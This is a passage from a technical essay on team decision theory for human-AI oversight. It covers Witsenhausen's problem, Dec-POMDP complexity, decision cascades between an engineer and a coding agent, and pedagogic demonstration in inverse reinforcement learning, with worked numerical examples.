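The linear pair is person-by-person optimal, as Ho points out. If the AI removes 96 percent of whatever it reads, making the values easier to read doesn't help it. If only the overseer switched, to +5 and −5, her moves would add 0.404 to the total and the AI's errors would still add 0.962, for about 1.37. If only the AI switched, it would treat every surplus as 5 tonnes one way or the other, and the total would be about 10. The engineer and the agent who stay at 6 are stuck in a similar way, but here neither side can try the better policy alone without making the total worse.

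Dynamic programming, the usual method for sequential decisions, doesn't solve this problem because it works backwards from the last decision. The AI's best response to a reading depends on which surpluses the overseer would have turned into that reading, and therefore on the overseer's policy, which hasn't been chosen yet. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, instead derive two equations that the two policies must satisfy together. These are conditions only for person-by-person optimality.

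The best joint policy is harder to find when the chain of correction is longer. If a senior engineer corrects a reviewing agent, which corrects a coding agent, the reviewing agent has to read one signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar studied a chain of three controllers and found three separate local minima in one example, even though they allowed only linear signalling. The lowest minimum changed abruptly at two values of the initial variance.

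### When an overseer should round

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove exactly when a linear pair is best. If σ is at most half the standard deviation of the scale error, a linear pair is best whatever the penalty on the overseer's moves. For larger σ, it is best only if k is above a threshold, which approaches 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, far above the standard k of 0.2. The theorem contradicts the 2020 numerical study, which treats k = 1 as a case where linear policies are best. However, the gain from a nonlinear policy at k = 1 may be tiny and come only from rare, very large surpluses.

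Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, no exactly optimal policy for the overseer belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions. The class includes every staircase with finitely many straight steps, so none of the policies in the tables can be exactly optimal. The theorem doesn't imply that such policies are much worse than the best one, and a good staircase may be all a team needs in practice.

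This is a reason for an overseer to use clear categories in some situations. Suppose an engineer decides how much testing each change needs, and the agent has to infer the amount from her brief comments. If she chooses only between no tests, a quick check and the full set, the agent will rarely misunderstand her. The signalling cost is that some changes will get a little more or less testing than they should. The best number of categories is smaller if her comments are vague and larger if the agent interprets them well.

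But the AI in Witsenhausen's problem only has to know where the overseer left the surplus, not the original x₀. If it had to estimate x₀ instead, the two-value policy would do badly, since knowing only the sign of x₀ leaves an average squared error of about 9.1, compared with 0.96 if the overseer does nothing. With that task, the cost no longer contains a product of the two members' decisions, and Lu and Li recount a proof by Bansal and Başar that linear policies are then best. For this task in the standard case, the overseer should make every surplus or shortage about 37 percent larger, which lowers the total cost to about 0.66.

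So the engineer should round if the agent only has to carry out the level of testing she chose. But if the agent will plan later work around how risky she thinks each change is, rounding removes information it needs.

### How hard the search is in general

Even very small coordination problems can be hard. Suppose two people each observe something and must choose compatible actions without talking. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, showed that if each has two possible actions, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether they have policies that always succeed. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If one person has three possible actions, the problem is NP-complete. No one has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, and a method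 for one would give a method for all of them. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, call this coordination problem "silent coordination" and show that with three or more people it is NP-complete even if everyone has only two actions.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, proved that a version of Witsenhausen's problem with whole numbers and arbitrary probabilities is also NP-complete. Olshevsky (2019), in *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, showed that even a roughly optimal policy is hard to find in the worst case. Unless every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a cost within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the best, for any ε above zero, on all problems with n possible surpluses and at most n² possible scale errors.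 With 100 possible surpluses, that factor is close to 10,000 when ε is small.

The proof turns the overseer's choice into a map-colouring problem. Olshevsky picks the scale errors so that the AI will confuse certain pairs of surpluses unless the overseer moves them by different amounts, just as neighbouring countries need different colours. The proof does not apply to the original problem with bell curves. Lu and Li report that Grover, Park and Sahai found policies for that problem whose cost is within a constant factor of the best for all values of k and σ.

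Repeated decisions make the best joint policy even harder to find. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a team problem in which members act over many steps and each sees only its own observations. Each member's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations that member might have had. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, there are 31 such sequences, so each member has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. A team of two has more than four quintillion pairs of policies.

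Bernstein and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), showed that the problem with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time method for the general case, without relying on any unproved assumption. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the added difficulty to the lack of a common belief. A single planner with incomplete information can replace its whole history with one set of probabilities, and its problem is in an easier class, PSPACE. Team members have different histories, so each has to allow for what the others may have seen. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

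Some special cases are much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. It also finds that letting team members communicate can improve the team's payoff but doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any of these classes.

### Planning from what both members know

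An assistance game is easier than a general Dec-POMDP because the overseer and the AI observe so many of the same things. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, use this kind of shared information by imagining a coordinator who knows only what all the team members know. Because the right choice between patching and rewriting depends on the overseer's private knowledge, the coordinator gives her a prescription, a rule for the current step that assigns an action to each thing she might know.

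In an assistance game where both sides see the current state and all past actions, the method works like this:

1. The coordinator starts with the shared prior belief about θ, the fact that only the overseer will learn.
2. It chooses a prescription for the overseer and an action for the AI. The AI has no private information, so it doesn't need a rule.
3. The overseer applies the prescription to the true θ, and everyone sees what she does.
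4. The coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which it can do because it knows the prescription, and starts the next step from there.

This is a single-agent planning problem with one hidden fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same reduction in their proof about optimal pairs.

In the library case, the AI chooses its practice after seeing the correction, so the coordinator can first choose among the overseer's four possible prescriptions. Always patching yields 6 and rewriting only under a ban yields 9.2, as in the earlier table. Always rewriting yields 4, and rewriting only when there is no ban yields 8.8. The coordinator picks the prescription that yields 9.2 and doesn't get stuck at 6, because choosing a prescription also determines what each correction will mean to the AI.

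The overseer and the AI don't need a real coordinator, because each can work out the coordinator's plan in advance and follow its own part. But they must arrive at the same plan. If the probability of a ban were 50 percent, rewriting only under a ban would earn as much as rewriting only without one, and if the two picked different plans, they would get every case wrong. They would need to agree beforehand on which plan to follow.

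The number of prescriptions also grows quickly. An overseer with 5 possible actions and 10 possible facts has 5¹⁰ prescriptions, almost ten million, at every step. The coordinator has to plan for every belief that might arise, and with 10 possible facts a belief consists of nine independent probabilities. If the AI also has private knowledge, as the agent that has read the whole codebase does, it needs its own prescriptions, and the coordinator has to choose the overseer's and the AI's together.

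The method helps most when the members share most of what they see. In Witsenhausen's problem they share no observations, since the overseer never sees the AI's reading and the AI never sees x₀. The coordinator would have to choose both complete policies at the start, which is the original problem. An oversight system can get closer to this situation if the AI gets only a garbled summary of each correction, or if the overseer can't tell which corrections the AI has seen. With a shared log of the exact corrections, both could still calculate the AI's belief about θ.

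## An overseer who judges first and an AI that decides last

The engineer in the library case knows whether the ban exists. Overseers often have only an impression, which may be wrong, and the AI has its own impression. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (Seo, Raman and colleagues, 2018) studies a chain of people or machines who judge the same yes-or-no fact in turn. Each gets a noisy private signal and sees the earlier verdicts, but not the signals behind them. Only the last verdict counts. They all agree on how bad each kind of error is, so they are a team in Radner's sense. *Social Teaching* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) introduced the model with equally noisy signals.

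Suppose the engineer judges first and the agent decides last. Thirty percent of code changes are faulty and the rest are sound. The engineer reads a change, scores it, and votes to accept or reject it. Her scores average 0 for faulty changes and 1 for sound ones, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The agent runs its own tests, which give a separate score of the same quality, then looks at her vote and decides whether to release the change. Releasing a faulty change is as bad as blocking a sound one.

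### The threshold rule

Someone who decides alone should accept a change if its score is above a threshold:

λ = 1/2 + σ² ln[c₁₀q / (c₀₁(1 − q))]

Here q is the probability that the change is faulty, σ² is the variance of the error in the score, c₁₀ is the cost of releasing a faulty change and c₀₁ is the cost of blocking a sound one. If q is 0.3 and the two costs are equal, the threshold is about −0.35. Because most changes are sound, the engineer accepts even some that score lower than the average faulty change. Her vote is wrong 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent if she accepted everything.

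The agent uses the same formula, but first updates q by Bayes' rule using the engineer's vote. At a threshold of −0.35, she accepts 91 percent of sound changes and 64 percent of faulty ones. Her vote to accept lowers the probability of a fault only from 30 to 23 percent, while her vote to reject raises it to 64 percent. The agent then releases the change if its own score is above −0.71 after an acceptance, or above 1.06 after a rejection. Its final decision is wrong 22.14 percent of the time, but if it ignored her vote, it would be wrong as often as she is.

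### Worse votes and better decisions

Seo and colleagues looked for the pair of beliefs that minimizes the final error. The error is lowest, at 21.86 percent, if the engineer acts as though 38 percent of changes were faulty and the agent acts as though 23 percent were. They call her belief open-minded, because it overweights the less likely possibility, and the agent's belief closed-minded, because it underweights that possibility.

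The engineer can still believe the odds are 30 percent and raise her threshold from −0.35 to 0.01, because her belief affects the team only through that threshold. She then accepts a change only if she is at least 59 percent sure that it is sound, up from 50 percent. Her own error rate rises from 25.3 to 26.2 percent.

The gain is small. The team makes three fewer wrong decisions per thousand changes, about 1.3 percent of its errors, while the engineer casts about nine more wrong votes. Having her vote at all, even at the solo-best threshold, prevents about 32 wrong decisions per thousand.

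The agent doesn't know the engineer's belief and assumes it is the same as its own. When both act on the true 30 percent, the agent reads her votes correctly, but the team still does worse than it could. The small gain above therefore doesn't come only from two wrong beliefs partly cancelling each other. The table gives the error rates from the model's formulas for several combinations of beliefs.

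| Engineer's threshold | Threshold the agent assumes | Her error | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | −0.35 | 25.3% | 22.14% |
| −0.10 | −0.35 | 25.7% | 21.94% |
| 0.01 | −0.35 | 26.2% | 21.99% |
| 0.01 | −0.71 (it believes 23% are faulty) | 26.2% | 21.86% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26.2% | 21.77% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 27.0% | 21.74% |

An agent that knows the engineer's threshold is 0.01 does better than the closed-minded agent, which loses some of the gain by misreading her. With a single yes-or-no vote, the two can remove at most 1.8 percent of the original errors, as the last row shows.

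The second row shows that the engineer can improve the result alone, even if the agent never learns that she has changed her policy. She couldn't do this in the library case because the agent ignored rewrites. Here the agent already responds to both votes, so the solo-best pair isn't person-by-person optimal. An overseer who simply gives a best response will therefore switch to a different policy.

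But the yes-or-no vote limits the team more than the threshold does. If she gave the agent her score instead, the team's error would fall to 20.4 percent, far lower than any threshold could achieve.

### When the vote makes a difference

The main theorem in Seo and colleagues gives the condition that the engineer's best belief q₁ has to satisfy. It can be written as

q₁/(1 − q₁) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × [F/S]

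where p₀ is the true probability of a fault, F is the probability that her vote changes the agent's decision if the change is faulty, and S is the same probability if the change is sound. In the paper, F appears as the difference between how often the agent releases faulty changes after an acceptance and after a rejection. S is the matching difference for sound changes that the agent blocks.

Suppose the agent keeps its cutoffs of −0.71 and 1.06. It releases the change if its own score is above 1.06 and blocks it if the score is below −0.71, so her vote matters only when the score is in between. The agent's score falls in that range for 62 percent of faulty changes but only 48 percent of sound ones, because many sound changes do so well in its tests that it would release them whatever she said. As a result, about 35 percent of the changes in that range are faulty, compared with 30 percent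 of all changes. If she uses 35 percent in the threshold formula, she gets −0.10, the value in the second row of the table.

Like the rational voters in the jury model, the engineer is choosing the best vote for the cases in which someone will use it, not trying to send a message.

Which way she should lean depends on the costs. The condition leaves her solo-best threshold unchanged if p₀ equals c₀₁/(c₀₁ + c₁₀), which is one half when the costs are equal. Rhim and Goyal argue that with equally noisy bell-curve signals, the first member's best belief lies between the true probability and this balance point. If releasing a faulty change cost three times as much as blocking a sound one, the balance point would be where 25 percent of changes are faulty. An engineer who knew that 30 percent were faulty should then act as though the share were slightly lower, and accept changes a little more often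 than she would alone.

Their argument relies on an inequality that they checked by plotting. Seo and colleagues prove a related result for any two noise levels. In the best pair of beliefs, the first member overweights the chance of a fault exactly when the second member's belief is below the balance point. Rhim and Goyal warn that the open-minded pattern may not hold for other kinds of noise, although the best beliefs will generally still differ from the true odds.

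The engineer's vote has no direct effect in this model, so a wrong vote does no harm if the agent corrects it. Leaning therefore does less harm than it would in most real oversight. If half of all changes instead went live on her vote alone, without her knowing in advance which half, and the agent's cutoffs stayed the same, her best threshold would be about −0.26. That is much closer to the solo-best −0.35, but not equal to it, because a very small move away from −0.35 barely reduces her accuracy and still helps the agent.

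### When one of them sees more clearly

The members of the chain also assume that everyone else's signal is as noisy as their own. This does little harm if the noise levels are similar. With a variance of 0.8 for the first member and 1 for the second, Seo and colleagues find the same pattern as before, with an open-minded first member and a closed-minded second.

The pattern changes when the first member has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the two possibilities are almost equally likely, the second member should favour the less likely one and the first the more likely one. The first member should be open-minded only when one possibility is much more likely than the other. Seo and colleagues suggest that the second member needs to stay open to the unlikely possibility because a noisier predecessor makes more mistakes.

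The agent's misreading of the engineer's votes probably explains much of this. Suppose the agent's tests have a variance of 0.25, the engineer's score still has a variance of 1, and 30 percent of changes are faulty. Both act on the true odds, but the agent treats her votes as if her score were as precise as its own tests. It decides wrongly in 13.9 percent of cases, which is no better than if it ignored her. If it used the correct variance for her score, its error rate would fall to 12.6 percent, and her best response would be to lean in the usual direction, from −0.35 to about −0.05.

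A company whose AI is more accurate than its overseers should therefore first tell the AI how often the overseers are wrong. Doing so removes 1.3 percentage points of error in this example. Changing the engineer's threshold removed at most 0.4 points in the earlier example, where the AI and the overseer were equally accurate.

### Probability weighting in human-AI teams

People often act as though small probabilities were larger than they are. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, describes this with a weighting function that turns a true probability p into the weight a person gives it. Seo and colleagues use a version by the economist Drazen Prelec,

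w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

where α and β are positive numbers that describe the person. If α is below 1, the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, and is therefore open-minded. If α is above 1, the person does the opposite. With the crossover at one half, an α of about 0.6 turns a true 30 percent into the 38 percent that suits the first member in the equal-noise example. A human with this bias would lean in the right direction without knowing anything about team theory.

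Seo and colleagues fitted Prelec functions to both members' best beliefs and measured the largest increase in final error across all values of p₀. When the first member had the less noisy signal, the fitted beliefs added at most about 0.0009 to the error, while correct beliefs added up to 0.0039. A team whose members misjudge the odds in complementary ways can therefore have a lower final error than a team whose members would each decide best alone. When the second member had the less noisy signal, the fitted beliefs added up to 0.0187 and correct beliefs up to 0.0060. A Prelec function always increases and can cross the true odds only once between 0 and 1, so it can't follow the more complicated pattern of the best beliefs in this case.

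The paper therefore recommends that an AI with a less noisy signal than the human's give advice first and the human make the final decision. If the AI's signal is noisier, the human should go first and the AI should decide, which the paper acknowledges is perhaps counterintuitive.

That advice is doubtful as a general rule. It rests on how well human-like beliefs match the ideal ones in each arrangement, and doesn't compare the final errors of the same two members in both orders. With variances of 1 and 0.25, a fault rate of 30 percent and correct beliefs about that rate, the comparison goes the other way:

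| | Second member assumes equal noise | Second member knows the first one's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Less noisy member decides last | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| Less noisy member votes first | 15.2% | 13.3% |

Whoever decides last can use every detail of their own score, but whoever goes first passes on only a yes or a no. It therefore makes sense for the one with the worse score to go first, since less is lost when that score's detail is dropped. Biased beliefs could change which order is better for a particular team, but its designers would have to work out both orders to know.

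Members may also choose the wrong partners. Seo and colleagues let the last member pick between a predecessor with the ideal open-minded belief and one who uses the true odds. When noise is equal, a last member with the ideal closed-minded belief always picks the wrong one, because it judges both by its own distorted view of the odds. They conclude that someone who knows the true odds should put the team together. That person would also have to look beyond individual accuracy. A company that tested engineers on their votes alone would prefer the one with an error rate of 25.3 percent to the more useful one with 26.2 percent.

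### Early movers in longer chains

Economists who study social learning have found the same conflict between being right and being informative, with other kinds of signals and with many more decisions. *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* gives a two-step example. A professor answers a yes-or-no question, and then a student who has heard the answer but not the reasons for it answers the same question. Each has a private signal between 0 and 1, and high values favour yes. The professor cares only about whether the student is right, and the student knows the professor's policy, so the student doesn't misread the professor's answer.

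Suppose both start out 80 percent sure that the answer is yes. To be right as often as possible himself, the professor should say yes whenever his signal is above 0.2, but to help the student most, he should say yes only when it is above one third. Using the higher threshold raises his own error rate from 16.0 to 17.8 percent and lowers the student's from 13.2 to 12.8 percent. The signals in this example don't follow a bell curve, so the result doesn't depend on the noise that Rhim and Goyal assumed.

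The professor should also lean further against the popular answer as it becomes more popular. At a starting belief of 80 percent he should be two thirds sure before he says yes, and at 90 percent he should be three quarters sure. Smith and colleagues show that this contrarian behaviour is efficient in every period of a long chain if the signals are log-concave. This means that the logarithm of the density of the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a signal favours one possibility over the other, curves downwards everywhere. Bell-curve noise meets this condition if the standard deviation is at least half the distance between the two average scores, so the engineer's score qualifies. Signals with only a few possible values generally don't.

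The earlier version of their paper also shows that a team can gain from having an option that is slightly worse whatever the facts are. When the evidence so far is just strong enough for everyone to take the same action, an extra action with almost the same payoff lets people reveal which way their private signal points. An engineer who accepts nearly everything might delay some acceptances by an hour to mark the ones she has doubts about.

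The benefit of revealing private information can be much larger if many later decisions depend on it. In *Learning from Others*, Vives (1997) compared people who each minimize their own errors in predicting an unknown number with a team that minimizes everyone's errors over time. He found that the people acting individually put too little weight on private information. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives 2009) gives a two-round version, in which everyone makes a prediction from a private signal, sees a noisy average of all the predictions, and predicts again.

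In one case that fits Vives's formulas, the precision (inverse variance) is 1 for the starting belief, 0.5 for each private signal and 5 for the noise in the average, and second-round losses count 95 percent as much as first-round losses. People who want only to be accurate in the first round put a weight of 0.33 on their own signals, while the best weight for the team is about 0.45. Moving to the team's weight raises the average squared error by about 6 percent in the first round and lowers it by about 18 percent in the second, so the discounted total falls by about 4 percent. Vives reports that with the same values and no last round, the selfish policy loses about 25 percent relative to the team's.

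In his simulations, the team relies more on private signals than selfish predictors do for the first several rounds, and less after that, when it can benefit from what everyone has already revealed. In the long run, with noisy averages, the precision of public knowledge grows only with the cube root of the number of rounds under either policy, because people rely less on their own signals as public knowledge improves. An overseer in a similar position should be most willing to give up accuracy in her first few verdicts on a new kind of case, when the AI knows least and has the most decisions ahead of it.

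## Expert demonstration and deliberate teaching

The agent learned something about each code change from the engineer's votes. An AI can also learn what she wants from her behaviour, such as how she weighs speed against safety, or which of two designs she has in mind. To do this, it has to guess why she acted as she did, and it usually assumes she was simply doing the task as well as she could.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

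A reward function scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total score under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the inverse problem has no unique answer, because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

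In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study all the reward functions that fit an expert's behavior. Suppose an engineer can repair a fault with a quick fix or a tested fix, each worth something between 0 and 1. If she always picks the tested fix, the AI can infer that it is worth at least as much as the quick one. That rules out half of all pairs of values, but the difference could still be 0.01 or 0.9. Now suppose a colleague always picks the quick fix and is known to lose at most 0.2 per case by doing so. The difference is then at most 0.2, and only 18 percent of all pairs remain. The colleague's choice helps because it differs from the best one and there is a known limit on how much worse it is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) addresses the harder case in which all the demonstrators are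 imperfect.

The human's uncertainty can also help. Laidlaw (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that preferences are easier to infer from yes-or-no decisions when the person deciding is less sure of the facts. An engineer who could see for certain which changes were faulty would reject those and accept the rest, however bad she thought each kind of error was. With noisy scores, she has to trade one error against the other, and her threshold shows how she weighs them. If 30 percent of changes are faulty and her score has the same noise as before, a threshold of −0.35 means she thinks the two errors are equally bad, while a threshold of 0.75 means she thinks releasing a faulty change is three times as bad as blocking a sound one.

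### The solo-expert assumption

An AI that reasoned this way would assume that the engineer set her threshold to make her own votes as good as possible. When she moves it to 0.01 to help the agent, the AI would conclude that she thinks releasing a faulty change is about 1.4 times as bad as blocking a sound one, when she thinks they are equally bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption "demonstration by expert". The human takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores what the AI will learn from it, so she follows her solo-best policy. A common softer version, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. The human chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β is the rationality coefficient. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action. This version still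 doesn't account for her wanting the AI to understand her.

A person trying to teach a task would often act differently from someone just trying to do it well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

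They proved this for an assistance game with a learning phase, in which the human acts and the AI watches, and a deployment phase, in which the AI acts alone. The AI gets no further evidence during deployment, so its best policy is to maximize reward for the average value of θ, the hidden payoff parameter, under its current belief. If the human acts as a solo expert, the AI's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning followed by that policy. But in some games, the human's best response to such an AI differs from acting as a solo expert. Even an AI that expects expert demonstrations can therefore learn more from someone who doesn't give them.

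### Paperclips and staples

The proof uses a small example in which a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. An AI sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human knows θ, and the AI knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

A solo expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, and one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. An AI that expects this makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, because θ then averages 0.25. After seeing one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50 in total, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

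Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more.

| She makes | Value of her items | AI makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own items, and the pair gains 4.08. The AI ends up believing θ is 0.5 when it is actually 0.49, but it makes the right items.

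To find out how far from 0.5 this is still worth doing, compare the two totals for any θ below 0.5. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The totals are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

For paperclips the condition is 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values she should make one of each. If the AI knew θ, it would make 50 of each over a slightly wider range, from 4/9 to 5/9. In the narrow strips at either end of that wider range, she would lose more by making one of each as a signal than she would gain from the AI's better choice.

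Teaching raises the pair's average earnings only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27, a gain of 25/92. The useful range covers only 11 percent of cases, and the gain within it averages 2.5. Even an AI that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to about 69.28, so the human's signal already provides nearly all the benefit that information could add. The theorem shows that solo-expert behaviour can fall short of the best, and in this example it does so by 0.4 percent.

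Teaching too much can also do harm. If she makes one of each whenever θ is between one third and two thirds, the AI still responds correctly to what it sees, but the pair's average falls to 68.1, below the 69 it earns when she doesn't teach at all. At θ = 0.35, for example, the pair gets 51 instead of the 59.8 it would get from staples.

This human can improve the result alone, unlike the engineer whose agent ignores rewrites. The AI already responds correctly when the human makes one of each, because a solo expert would occasionally do the same. Pooling is harder to escape when solo experts never take the informative action.

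### Teaching an AI where the rewards are

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested deliberate teaching in a simulation where it mattered much more. A robot moves around a grid, and the reward at each point is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. Each feature is centred on a place that both the human and the AI know, but only the human knows the weights. She steers the robot for the first half of the available time. The AI then estimates the weights by a standard inverse method and takes over the steering.

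Computer programs played the humans. One kind followed the solo-expert policy, and the other, the teaching program, followed an approximate best response to the AI's method. Because the AI tries to reproduce the mix of features it saw, the teaching program first calculated the average mix that a person with the same weights would show over many paths. It then chose a single path that came close to that mix while still collecting reward. In the paper's illustrated example, the expert program went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the AI learned little besides that location. The teaching program visited both areas of high reward.

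Regret here is the reward the AI loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. Each figure covers 500 random sets of weights.

| Features | Human's policy | AI's regret | Squared error in the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Solo expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teaching | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Solo expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teaching | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With ten features, teaching barely improved the AI's estimate of the weights but cut its regret by almost three quarters. Being wrong about rewards in places the AI would never go doesn't add to its regret, so a good teacher doesn't spend time on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the gap between demonstration and teaching as especially large with ten features. But the gap in regret was only slightly larger with ten features (11.8) than with three (11.1), and teaching cut regret by a much larger proportion with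 three.

This comparison favours the teacher in two ways. The regret figures cover only what the AI does after the demonstration, so they leave out whatever reward she gave up on her longer route. She also knows exactly which method the AI uses to learn from her.

### Waiting as a signal

In the grid experiment, the AI expected a solo expert throughout. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) compared pairs in which the human and the AI were suited to each other. A human and a robot cook together, and at every step each prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and both get a reward of 1 only if they make the right dish.

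The robot begins with meat in either case. A solo-expert human who wants soup starts with any of the three ingredients, because soup needs them all. If she wants a sandwich, she starts with meat or bread. The robot knows she chooses this way and draws the right conclusions, but after seeing bread it still can't be sure which dish she wants. In the best joint policy, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup.

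With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the best joint policies always produced the right dish, while the solo-expert pairs failed up to half the time. A better reading of the human's actions wouldn't have helped the failing pairs, because the robot already had the correct model of her and her policy didn't contain the information the robot needed.

Malik and colleagues tested simulated humans with and without Boltzmann mistakes. With four recipes, and averaging over robots with different models of the human, teaching humans succeeded more than 90 percent of the time whether or not they made these mistakes. Solo experts succeeded about 70 percent of the time when they made no mistakes and 40 percent when they did.

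In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) ran a similar cooking task with four recipes and varied how exact the human's choices were. They solved for a pair of policies in which the human considers what the robot will infer from her choices, and the robot expects her to do so.

| Human's rationality coefficient β | Success with solo-expert behaviour | Success with teaching |
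|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Exact | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, teaching adds little because the human's actions are mostly noise and the robot can infer little from them. At β = 2.5, a teaching human who makes frequent mistakes does about as well as a solo expert who never makes any.

In one of their examples, the human does the same thing under both approaches and only the robot's interpretation changes. She wants soup, but the robot expects salad. On her second turn she waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm it, so it switches to soup. The literal robot infers nothing from the wait and continues with the salad. In such a case, the whole improvement comes from the AI, and the overseer doesn't need to change her behaviour.

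### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

An expert acting alone can reveal little about what she wants because she is so good at the task. If one action is best whatever her goal, she always takes it, while a less capable person might not. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* whether an AI could learn more from people who choose badly, if it knew how they err.

They measured this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a payoff parameter θ and the human's policy, it is

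I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, usually counted in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. No method of inference can learn more about θ from her behaviour, on average, than this amount.

One of their proofs uses a choice between two actions, which could be a reviewer approving a change or leaving it out. Approving is worth θ, a whole number from 1 to 4 here, and leaving it out is worth 0. An exactly rational reviewer always approves, so the mutual information is zero. A Boltzmann-rational reviewer with β = 1 approves 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent of the time when θ is 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Each θ gives a different rate, so an AI that knew her exact rate would know θ, and the mutual information is the full 2 bits. The proof works for any number of possible values of θ.

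An AI sees choices, though, and has to estimate the rate from them. In this example, a single choice carries only about 0.07 of the 2 bits. To tell a θ of 3 from a θ of 4, the AI has to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 2 percent. That takes many reviews, and the team loses θ every time she leaves out a good change.

The information also has to be useful to the AI. As long as the AI faces the same choice as the reviewer, approving is right for every θ, so the AI gains nothing by learning θ. Chan and colleagues construct new situations in which θ matters. Suppose the AI can later take a gamble that pays θ with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 3 or 4, but not if it is 1 or 2, and an AI that had watched only exact reviewers couldn't tell whether to take it.

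Their simulations also show the effect in 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. They compared a rational person with eight kinds of irrational one, including people who plan only a few steps ahead, people who expect good luck, and people who overestimate their control over events. With enough observations, seven of the eight kinds had at least one setting at which the AI learned more than it did from the rational person. Only a distorted sense of gains and losses never helped. Many other settings made the inference worse, so the result doesn't show that irrationality usually helps.

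In a driving simulation, a person wants to merge between two slower cars, and the AI tries to learn how much the person cares about keeping up speed. It starts with four equally likely weights for speed, so it has 2 bits to learn. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the AI learns almost nothing. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if speed matters little but leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot, so the AI learns about 1 bit.

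Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them. That looks like a poor general policy for overseers, because the mutual information measures what the AI learns but not the losses the behaviour causes, such as when a driver leaves the road. A mistake may be informative, but a deliberate teacher chooses an action for what it conveys and accepts a loss only when the AI's better decisions make up for it, as the human does at θ = 0.49.

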